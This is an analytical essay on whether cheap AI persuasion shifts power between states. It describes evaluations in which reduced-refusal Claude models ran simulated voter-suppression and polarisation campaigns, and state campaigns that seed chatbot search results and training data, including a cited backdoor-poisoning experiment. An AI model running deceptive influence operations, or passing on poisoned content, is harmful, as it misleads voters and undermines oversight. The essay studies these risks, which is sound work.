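A rich small state such as the United Arab Emirates looks well placed under Horowitz's theory. It can buy whatever is for sale and create a new unit with foreign staff instead of reforming an old ministry, as it did for Project Raven. But the skill belongs to a few hired people and may leave with them, which is a weakness under Ding's theory. For example, one person ran the whole operation that Anthropic linked to Emirati officials.

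In a large, poor state, government departments may be slow to change, but many people outside them do digital work for a living. Anthropic's cases in Bangladesh and Kenya fit this pattern, because a party supporter ran one and a marketer ran the other. These methods cost little, so money should be a small obstacle. People who gain the skill this way will probably use it first in disputes within their own country, because a local marketer knows the local audience and has paying customers there.

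The private firm has the advantage under both theories because it can change how it works in a week and open an office wherever skilled people already live. But that doesn't give it an audience. IntelEye's agents got little engagement even though it had experienced founders and a capable model.

### Can a model do the staff's work?

If AI agents could run a whole campaign by themselves, an organisation would hardly need to hire or retrain anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic reported testing this with a version of Claude Mythos Preview that had less training to refuse harmful requests. The company placed the model on simulated social media platforms with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it had to use fake grassroots accounts to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find a society's divisions and inflame them with messages tailored to each group.

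Each scenario had 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview met 59.5 per cent of them in the voter suppression scenario and 42.1 per cent in the polarisation scenario, compared with 54.4 and 33.7 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas or coordinate its posts effectively by itself. Outside evaluators reached similar results. The version Anthropic gave to its partners scored close to zero because it generally refused to take part.

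Later models did much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a redesigned test with a maximum score of 32. The model had to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks while the platforms banned its accounts and limited how often it could post. The scores below are medians of eight attempts at the hardest level, again for versions with less training to refuse.

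| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic changed the scoring between the two tests, so these figures can't be compared with April's percentages. The company's own judgements are a better guide to the progress. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it judged the model to be "well below" the level needed to run an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. To pass that threshold, a model must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

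Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold, and Claude played the people the campaign was meant to influence. Both are good reasons for caution, particularly the second. The simulation also gave the model tools for creating and acquiring accounts. Real accounts are harder to get, and most of those IntelEye bought did not work.

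The test therefore measures a campaign's office work much better than its effect on the public. A model now seems able to do much of that office work. Outsiders can't use the version Anthropic tested, but they can remove the safeguards from an open model. If open models stay four to ten months behind, people could download one capable of matching Mythos 5.1's score between January and July 2027. After that, an experienced person would still be worth hiring for their contacts among editors and their knowledge of how platforms currently catch fake accounts.

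### More content than people want

An agent that writes ten times as many posts gains little if nobody wants to read them. *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an essay on generative AI by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, makes this argument. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they have time to read. Most people see few of them, and the heavy readers are a small minority who tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions. A larger supply doesn't give that minority more time to read or give anyone else a reason to start. The essay also argues that better fakes would probably matter little, because a real photograph with a false caption already satisfies people who want to believe it.

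As this argument would predict, hardly anyone visited the invented news websites. Demand limits persuasion by chatbot less than it limits persuasion by article, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true can get a slanted answer even if they would never have opened a propaganda website. Participants in the persuasion experiments had not gone looking for propaganda either, yet a single conversation shifted their views. But people seldom ask assistants about politics, which helps explain why the eight-week field experiment found such a small effect.

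AI agents can also approach people instead of waiting for readers. They can reply under a post that thousands of people are already reading, or message someone privately. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist began with the activist's contacts. An agent that approaches strangers lacks that advantage, and the public evidence doesn't yet show that many strangers respond. A popular assistant doesn't need to approach anyone, because its users start the conversation.

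### Owning the assistant

More than a billion people use AI assistants, and a few companies own the most popular ones. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that chatbots can analyse an audience, write material for it and distribute the result. Communications firms and marketing professionals used to divide those tasks. The owner of a popular assistant has the model, the data and the distribution channel in one product.

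The audience is the part of the capability that spreads least, because someone who copies a model doesn't get its users. People tend to stay with the assistant that came with their phone or office software, or that remembers their earlier conversations. A government could pay for a national assistant and install it in every school and public office, but that would give it an audience at home, where it probably has other ways to be heard. To reach voters abroad, it would have to persuade them to choose its product over one they already use.

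DeepSeek's popularity outside China shows that foreigners will sometimes make that choice. RUSI's commentary warned that DeepSeek's chatbot censored itself in real time and stored users' data beyond democratic oversight. It also said that people unwittingly reveal their attitudes to an assistant, so whoever holds the records could learn a lot about a foreign population. But DeepSeek is Chinese, so its success did little to spread this channel beyond the United States and China. The French company Mistral also has an assistant, but it has far fewer users than the leading American ones.

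### Writing for chatbots

A government without a popular assistant can still try to influence the text that companies' assistants use. Assistants get some of their information from their training text. For recent or unusual questions, they usually search the web, select a few pages and base their answer on them. Some firms help businesses get their pages selected, a service called generative engine optimisation.

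The Hanover Institute, the fake think tank that Piro set up for Israel's government advertising agency, relied on the same methods. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), all but one of its 124 headlines opened with the sort of question people type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports totaled more than 560,000 words. The website also had a file meant to show AI systems what a site contains and how to read it. At first this was the standard file from Res, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots, and it didn't describe the institute.

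The reports looked scholarly. Alice Lee, an analyst at the disinformation tracker NewsGuard, says in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, and the reports had both. A few contradicted the Israeli government, including one that rejected Prime Minister Netanyahu's theory that foreign funding of American universities explains antisemitic incidents. But the Guardian counted 454 citations of a single study of Facebook comments across 88 reports, some of them on unrelated subjects such as land registration.

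404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found two invoices to Piro, for $900,000 and $100,000. Divided among the reports Israel received, the total comes to about $8,000 each, even though AI appears to have written most of them. The actual cost per report was probably lower, because the larger invoice also covered audience research, scripts and distribution.

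The campaign did get some citations. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research by the Hanover Institute, ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned of the controversy over the institute's funding. That question named the institute, so the test doesn't show how often the reports influenced answers to ordinary questions about Gaza. The warning was possible because journalists had already exposed the site, with help from Piro's filings at the US Justice Department, which a covert operation would not leave.

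Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, who has reported on the Hanover Institute, told The Guardian that such campaigns do influence chatbots but are "not changing the polls". But the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose by nearly 20 points between 2022 and April 2026, so polls could not show whether a campaign had slowed that rise by a point or two. The Hanover Institute also only began publishing in August.

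Cleveland-Stout worries more about training data, because a model that has absorbed a claim in training can repeat it without citing a source. The seven websites run by Clock Tower X appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that a company can block a website from an assistant's live searches but has no similar fix once the text is in the training data. It cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise a model. Those documents, however, taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answer about Gaza is surely harder, because the training text contains thousands of competing accounts.

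### Questions with few other answers

Russia has similar plans. Files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions, describe a programme called "Project 2026". It includes networks of fake Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026).

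Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian claims vary widely, largely because researchers ask different questions. The highest recent figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent.

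All the questions were about known "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. One was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral's model once answered yes without any caveat. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both count as repeating the claim, although a reader would learn very different things from them.

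The gap between the two models is clearer in how they presented the claims. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and Mistral's model in only 20 per cent. Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent (about 20 per cent of all 128 answers), and Mistral's model in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all 128).

GDI asked Mistral's model the Volnoye question eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. If GDI repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions. The study shows that the weakness exists, but with so few questions and only two models, it can't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

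Other studies give lower figures. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported or amplified the claims of a Russian front group, another 31 per cent used the claims without naming their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them. In *Talking points*, a study by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 18 per cent of answers showed traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or linked to pro-Kremlin sources, according to Riddle, a journal about Russia. Questions about NATO or peace talks produced such links far more often than questions about refugees.

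In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report more reassuring results. They built an automated system to audit chatbots on a larger scale and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. The difference held even for questions about stories the Kremlin was actively promoting, and it was larger for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

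Data voids, which are subjects with little credible coverage, can account for much of the difference between these results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little evidence that Russia had deliberately manipulated the models. Chatbots could cite Kremlin-linked sites simply because there was no credible source to cite instead. Outsiders are therefore likely to have the most influence over chatbots on obscure subjects, such as who controls a particular village or what a minister in a small country has done. Countries with few independent newspapers, or with little reliable material online in their own languages, are probably the most exposed.

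The owner of an assistant can also reduce that influence. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, so blocking known sites may not be enough when other pages carry the same story. GDI has an interest in this remedy because it has long compiled exclusion lists for advertisers, but it still reported the disappointing result.

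## Would wider access even out power between states?

Wider access to AI persuasion would not necessarily make states more equal in power. Outsiders can sometimes get a claim into a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot's owner can change those answers for everyone. Some people expect cheap tools to help weak states most. Others expect the owners of models, platforms and assistants to gain most, however many people can use their products. A third group thinks the divide between open and closed societies matters most, and that open societies will lose.

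### What a weak state gains

North Korea's hacking is the best precedent for the view that wider access helps weak states. Goldsmith and Russell, in *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), point out that it takes little skill or money to harm a country as dependent on computers as the United States. An attack on Sony that investigators attributed to North Korea cost the company up to $35 million, and in 2016 North Korean hackers reportedly would have stolen $1 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York if they hadn't made a spelling mistake. The United States could do little in return by hacking, because North Korea has few computer systems worth attacking.

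American officials also feared losing an exchange of attacks. In 2012 they planned to retaliate against Iran for disrupting American banks' websites, but dropped the plan after the treasury secretary warned that the banks could not withstand a second round.

Persuasion is also cheap to start, but while a hacker can profit directly from stolen money, a persuader has to win people over one by one, so the cost rises with the size of the target country. At the $48 per vote that Chen and colleagues estimated, gaining 1 per cent of the vote would cost $720,000 in a country where 1.5 million people vote and $72 million where 150 million do. The ratio matters more than the totals, because it suggests that a large state can influence a small neighbour's election much more easily than the neighbour can influence the large state's.

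Small states have a better chance of influencing a decision when only a few people make it. The operator linked to Emirati officials focused on a few UN experts and European politicians, so the size of Europe's population did not affect its work.

When every state has a tool, it changes their relative power only if it replaces something that strong states had more of. AI can replace some of the writers, translators and planners that large intelligence services employ, so middle powers (states with regional influence and substantial resources that are not leading world powers) should catch up in producing persuasive material. They would still have fewer broadcasters, allies and foreign customers than great powers.

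### What the owners gain

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo accepted that the balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools. But he expected the largest ideologies to have the most money and data, and their tools to improve with use. The advantage from data looks weaker now that experiments have found little benefit from personalisation. His argument about use seems stronger, because the owner of a popular assistant can learn from its users' conversations every day.

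In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes describes how this advantage could become hard to reverse. She imagines an assistant that is reliably right about things its users can check, such as local news or which product to buy. The users come to trust it on things they can't check and let it summarise the news for them. They also find it hard to switch because it manages so much of their daily life. Barnes thinks there may be a point after which whoever controls such systems could also take over any attempt to certify them as truthful.

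Companies own the assistants, though, and a company's home government benefits only if it can direct the company. US companies do not always cooperate with their government. Facebook, for example, complained to the White House about the Pentagon's fake accounts. Beijing probably has more control over Chinese companies, but their assistants have fewer users in the West. A company that slanted its answers would also risk losing foreign customers if an auditor or a disgruntled employee exposed it. That risk makes hidden persuasion more attractive for one very important decision than for everyday use.

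The two views are compatible because they concern different rivals. Turkey or Brazil could use cheap models and contractors to gain influence over its neighbours while its own citizens got more of their information from American AI assistants. It would then be stronger within its region but more exposed to American influence.

### Do open societies lose to closed ones?

Goldsmith and Russell argue that several American strengths become weaknesses in this kind of contest. Americans choose their leaders in elections that the government can't lawfully control, so a foreign power that changes voters' beliefs can change who governs. The Constitution also limits the government's power to regulate political speech. After Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, someone released them a few at a time, and American news media covered them for weeks. The Panama Papers,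 a leak about hidden wealth, contained worse allegations about Vladimir Putin, but he controlled how Russian media covered them, and they caused him little political trouble.

Openness about losses can encourage further attacks. When the American government announces that a foreign state has attacked it and then responds with only a few indictments or weak sanctions, other states learn that they would face little punishment for an attack. American law also forbids the CIA to run covert operations intended to influence opinion at home, which makes it harder to spread propaganda abroad on an internet that Americans also read. Such limits are not absolute, as the US military's vaccine campaign showed. Goldsmith and Russell decline to predict whether these weaknesses outweigh what the United States gains from digital technology.

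*Information Attacks on Democracies* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) offers a theory of why the same propaganda can stabilize one government and destabilize another. It distinguishes common political knowledge, which nearly everyone in a society accepts, from contested political knowledge, which people argue about. A democracy needs common knowledge about how elections work and who won, and benefits from argument about taxes or schools. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, but benefits when nobody knows how many others oppose the ruler or which opposition groups are real. Flooding the public with fake voices therefore helps an autocrat at home and damages a democracy abroad.

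The theory also explains why closed regimes have reason to be afraid. Such a regime can look very stable until people learn what their neighbours think. Before 2011, Tunisia's government made people support it in public, so its opponents couldn't tell how numerous they were. Facebook let them find out, and mass protests followed. Putin blamed the American State Department for protests in Russia in 2011. Goldsmith and Russell agree that propaganda can work in authoritarian states, and they judge China more exposed than Russia because more of Chinese life takes place online.

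AI persuasion seems better at creating confusion than at showing people that others also oppose their ruler, which is the knowledge that brings down an autocrat. A thousand fake accounts can make people doubt who is real. A private conversation with a chatbot may turn someone against their government, but they won't learn from it that their neighbours have turned too. People need to see one another's anger to start a protest, and a regime that owns the platforms can hide it. However, chatbots in the petition experiments gained signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, and an autocracy may have many opponents who have never acted.

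Closed regimes can also block foreign assistants and install their own, so for now open societies are probably easier to influence from outside. But open societies also survive it better, because a democracy that makes a bad choice under foreign influence can vote again in a few years. A single successful campaign could end an autocrat's rule, which gives him a strong reason to treat even honest foreign broadcasting as an attack.

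### Two powers or many

If influence spread more evenly, political scientists would disagree about whether the world would be more stable. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of dominant powers grew from two to many. They defined a stable system as one in which no state dominates, most states survive and large wars don't happen.

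Part of their argument rests on the number of possible pairs of states. A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two states make one pair, five make 10 and 20 make 190. When there are only two states, every dispute sets the same rivals against each other, but among 20, two that quarrel over a border may need each other on trade, and these cross-cutting ties give both a reason to hold back. A state with one rival can also give it full attention, while a state with 19 others can give each only about 5 per cent on average, which makes it harder for any two to drive each other into an arms race.

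Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the opposite view, thought that divided attention led to miscalculation. Two superpowers that watched each other closely would understand the danger, and each was strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. More pairs of states also mean more that could have a crisis. If each of 190 pairs had a 1 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year, there would be about two crises a year on average, compared with one a century for a single pair.

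In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman found that both sides were partly right because they were describing different things: how military power is distributed, and whether states have divided into two hostile camps. In the Second World War, several great powers fought in two camps. By the early 1970s there were two superpowers, but the camps had loosened. In data on major powers from 1816 to 1965, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. In the 20th century, wars were more likely when alliances formed two tight camps, but the 19th-century data seemed to contradict this.

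AI persuasion doesn't give a country an army, so it is unlikely to create new great powers in Waltz's sense. It could do more to affect the ties between states. Wayman notes that a state under pressure can inflame a side issue to split the coalition against it, so cross-cutting ties can be exploited as well as relied on. In a small example, the Russian hoax about Stepan Bandera stirred up an old quarrel between Poland and Ukraine, both opponents of Russia.

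Secrecy also weakens Deutsch and Singer's argument that the world is more stable with more powers. In a world of two powers, the victim of an influence operation knows whom to suspect. If 20 states are capable, the victim has 19 states to suspect as well as private firms, and operations can run in either direction between any of the 190 pairs of states. Having to divide limited attention among many states may slow an arms race, but it also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an operation.

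### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Waltz thought that even the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer if it happened slowly. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), his published debate with Scott Sagan, he argued that no leader would start a war in which they might lose several cities. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack if the enemy can't be sure of destroying all of it first. On this reasoning, a few bombs make a weak state much safer from a strong one.

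Sagan replied that organisations control the weapons, and that they have habits and interests a rational leader would not choose. Military officers may favour attacking before a rival is ready, and complicated safety systems fail in ways that nobody expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test of a long-range missile, which the Soviet Union could have mistaken for an attack.

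Waltz's argument depends on attacks being enormous, rare and easy to trace. An influence operation is usually small, and dozens may be running at once behind contractors and invented journalists. A threat deters someone if the chance of being blamed, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what they expect to gain. If an operation is worth $1 million to its sponsor and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of proving who ordered it, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million. Few governments would impose such a penalty for fake articles that may have had no readers, and they would have to impose it again for the next set.

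The victim's legal options are limited too. Goldsmith and Russell explain that propaganda, data theft and minor disruption fall below the level at which international law permits armed force in reply. The United States may be able to win any contest above that level, but a weak opponent does not need to escalate that far. A threat to answer propaganda with propaganda is also unconvincing if the opponent controls its own media.

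Sagan's side of the debate applies better to AI persuasion. As more organisations gain the capability, more of them will have staff who misread instructions, act on their own initiative or, like the Russian group in Latin America, exaggerate their successes. One such mistake does far less damage than a nuclear accident, but there are many more chances to make one.

### What happens when both sides spend more

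If threats don't stop influence operations, states will have to rely on defence. Whether that can work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when attacker and defender both invest more.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. If there are N flaws and each side finds x, the attacker will have x(N − x)/N usable ones on average:

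| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. After the halfway point, the defender has repaired so many flaws that most of the attacker's further discoveries are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where a small defending force leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one covers the whole front.

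The pattern isn't universal. A warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile will stop a fairly constant share of them, so if the attacker doubles its missiles and the warship doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through. To reverse this, the defender would need to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that rely on deceiving people to future research, but they list four conditions that together shift the advantage from attack to defence. Persuasion meets two of them reasonably well. Attackers can find gaps, such as obscure subjects and languages with little reliable news. A strong defence can also defeat an attack at a given point, since a later correction undid a chatbot's promotion of a conspiracy theory in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

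The argument also requires that tiny successes have no combined effect, which is more doubtful. A shift of 1 percentage point is negligible in almost any single district, but the same shift in every district can decide a national election.

The remaining condition is that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. Persuasion looks more like missile defence in this respect, because nobody can list every false story that someone might invent, whereas a program has a finite number of flaws. The number of voters is finite, but a defender needs their attention as much as an attacker does, and a government can't hold a 14-minute conversation with every citizen each time a rumour appears. More spending may well favour attackers for some time as a result. The owner of a platform or assistant comes closest to full coverage because its corrections can reach all its users, so a small state's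 defence may depend on foreign companies.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies usually shift the balance between offense and defense. The debate is partly about a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, objects that deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. This objection is especially strong for persuasion, because a successful operation may cause no deaths.

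*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states fare worst when the attacker's advantage is moderate, because they must arm heavily and still fight large wars. When the advantage is very large, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. This offers little reassurance about AI persuasion, because an influence campaign seldom ends in a decisive victory, and the loser of one election can start work on the next.

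### Sealed blocs of belief

Over decades, persuasion might change which ideologies divide the world, as well as which states are strongest. Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species competing for territory. Better tools could help each ideology keep its followers and recruit new ones. Because access would be uneven, he expected a fairly rapid shift to fewer, stronger ideologies. He also expected these to have fewer internal splits, because the same tools would standardise what their followers believed.

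Barnes describes how groups could seal themselves off from outside views. Parents who fear that a rival's AI will manipulate their children have a reason to restrict them to systems that share the family's views. AI tutors could then teach those views more consistently than any school, and adults might choose companions or virtual preachers that strengthened their existing beliefs. Everyone could regard this as protection against misinformation. In the extreme case, Barnes foresees either lasting authoritarian rule or separate populations that share too few beliefs to cooperate.

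She presents this as the pessimistic outcome. In her central scenario, authoritarian states gain much more control, but democracies become only somewhat more polarised, and about 1 per cent of people give money to an AI-led cult or regularly talk to its chatbot. In her optimistic scenario, most people use assistants that independent groups have certified as truthful. She wrote in 2021, so the five-year versions of these scenarios describe roughly the present, and parts of more than one have come true. Bots can now pass as people, as she feared, but publicly known state campaigns have mostly been crude.

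Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. People change sides slowly, with only about 5 per cent of Americans switching between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She thought most earlier alarms about a decline in public reasoning had been wrong. In the comments, one reader cited a study of 2.2 billion Google advertisements that found small effects. Another insisted that direct marketing had a long record of measurable success, but named no studies when pressed.

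Kokotajlo replied to her that making censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubling the effect of propaganda would be enough to create the danger, even without irresistible chatbots. He described a hypothetical 2026 in which an hour a week of slanted content moved people four percentile points along the political spectrum instead of two. No one appears to have measured either quantity, so his version is still a guess, but it requires much less capable technology.

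A more serious problem for both of them is that AI's persuasive effects fade within a year. Barnes answers that the persuader only needs people to come back before the effect wears off. That would work for an assistant people use every day, but not for a foreign operator who gets one conversation. Sealed blocs would therefore need an owner who controls most of what people read and can stop them from switching to a rival.

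Some people also hope that truth will win if every side can argue equally well. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of easy access to information had not made truth win. The experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that truth has only a limited advantage, since chatbots that were free to lie could persuade people too.

If such blocs did form, their effect on relations between states would depend on where their boundaries fell. Blocs that matched two groups of allied countries would remove the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer relied on, and create the hostile camps that Wayman linked to war in the 20th century. If the blocs crossed borders instead, many governments would have citizens who trusted a foreign movement more than their own state. China is the large country best placed to build a sealed bloc, since its government supervises both the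 platforms and the assistants. Yet propaganda could not save its Covid policy, which people could judge from their own experience of lockdown.

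## Could wider access make conflict more likely?

Even without changing which states are strongest, AI persuasion could harm world stability by making wars, coups or civil wars more likely. It might make leaders overconfident, stir up the public so that leaders can't compromise, spread false reports during a crisis, or lead a government to blame the wrong state. Researchers have been able to look for these effects in three conflicts since May 2025, but counting fake videos is much easier than finding out why a government went to war.

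### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders sometimes fail to find one. In his simplest example, two players must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

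The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, claiming the same territory. Suppose both think A would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the territory. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will let A have up to 0.7, so both prefer any split that gives A a share between those figures to war.

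Now suppose A's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.8, while B's leaders put A's chance at only 0.5. A wants at least 0.7 of the territory and B will offer at most 0.6, so they can't agree on a deal. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

Fearon explains that such gaps can arise when leaders believe nationalist claims that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. Leaders may also have secret information, for example about their weapons or about how long their people would support a war. They can't close the gap by telling each other what they know, because each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. War can also break out because neither side trusts the other to keep an agreement.

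### How persuasion could widen or close the gap

An influence operation could cause a war in this model by pushing the two sides' estimates far enough apart, but the effect would have to be large. If both sides start by putting A's chance of winning at 0.6 and persuasion raises A's estimate to 0.7, A will want at least 0.6 of the territory and B will still offer up to 0.7, so they can still reach a deal. A chatbot achieved a shift of roughly ten points in the persuasion experiments, but those involved ordinary people's opinions about policy rather than generals' estimates of their own forces.

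Propaganda that makes war look less harmful, such as videos of quick and painless victories, may be more dangerous than arguments about whose army is stronger. If each side came to believe that war would cost it only 0.03, a disagreement of 0.07 would be enough to rule out a deal.

Fake accounts could also mislead a government about the public mood in a rival country. If thousands of them complain about the burden of war, the government may conclude that the rival's people would soon give up. The real public may be much more determined, and the government would then refuse an offer it ought to accept. As more states and contractors learn to create fake accounts on this scale, intelligence services will have less reason to treat social media as a guide to public opinion.

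Persuasion can also close a gap. If someone convinced A's leaders that their chance was 0.65 instead of 0.8, A would settle for 0.55 and B would still offer up to 0.6. But B would struggle to convince them, even with a better chatbot, because A knows that B would say the same thing if it were weak. A's leaders would be more likely to believe a neutral mediator or their own analysts.

### Leaders who can't back down

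Even leaders who agree about the likely outcome of a war may be unable to accept a compromise. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A's leader would lose office for accepting less than 0.65 of the territory, and B's leader would lose office for giving up more than 0.55. Several deals would suit both countries, but none would let both leaders stay in office. Fearon points out that princes often bought, sold and divided land before nationalism made this much harder. A campaign that convinced the public that any concession was treason would leave even less room for compromise.

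AI's persuasive effects fade, but this offers less protection in a crisis than in an election, because the most dangerous part of a crisis may last only days. A newcomer would have little time to start millions of conversations, though, so most of the pressure would come from posts and television, or from assistants and platforms that people already use.

Governments and their supporters often create this pressure themselves, without encouragement from abroad. During the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan lifted its ban on X, and a Pakistani news outlet described the move as part of an effort to counter India's account of events. The Hindu nationalist account Jaipur Dialogues told its 460,000 followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

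### Four days in May 2025

The crisis began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for an international inquiry. On 7 May India launched missile strikes on Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back. The two nuclear-armed states stopped fighting on 10 May.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts about the conflict. Most of the false posts were not AI-generated. The most common technique on both sides was to present old or unrelated footage, such as film of Gaza, as new fighting. Clips from military video games were also common. Of 437 posts the researchers examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note, the correction that X's users can attach to a misleading post.

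Some AI-generated content reached large audiences. An image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins got 9.6 million views, and a fabricated video showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. But the most alarming false stories came from television, where several Indian channels reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad.

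A single post falsely claiming that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi had 2 million views, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). ISD also found that some false claims passed from social media into the national news and back. Khan and colleagues report that an Indian minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared the Karachi story, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill. This is the closest their evidence comes to a false report influencing someone in government, and sharing a post is a much less serious act than ordering an attack.

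The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in 2026 that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. This is a judgement about what might have happened. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, compared false content across several platforms but did not try to measure its effect on public opinion. The fighting also stopped after four days, while false reports were still spreading.

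The crisis may have stopped partly because of what BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls "mutual confidence". Each side trusts the other not to force it into either humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation, because both fear nuclear war. Fabricated scenes of humiliation could undermine that trust. One AI-generated image showed India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, directing Pakistan's army chief to sign the ceasefire.

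A false report would also be unlikely to trigger a nuclear attack between India and Pakistan within minutes. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* explains that both countries, unlike the Cold War superpowers, must take several preparatory steps before they could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Those steps give leaders time to check what has happened.

False beliefs may even have made it easier to stop the fighting. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* notes that both sides declared victory. Neither government therefore had to present the ceasefire as a defeat. But these beliefs may do harm in the next crisis. Pakistan now commemorates its victory every 16 May, and *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares the different accounts of the crisis because they matter for what could come next. In Fearon's terms, two countries that both remember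 winning are likely to overestimate their chances. The generals presumably know their real losses, but they will face publics that expect another victory.

### Two wars with Iran

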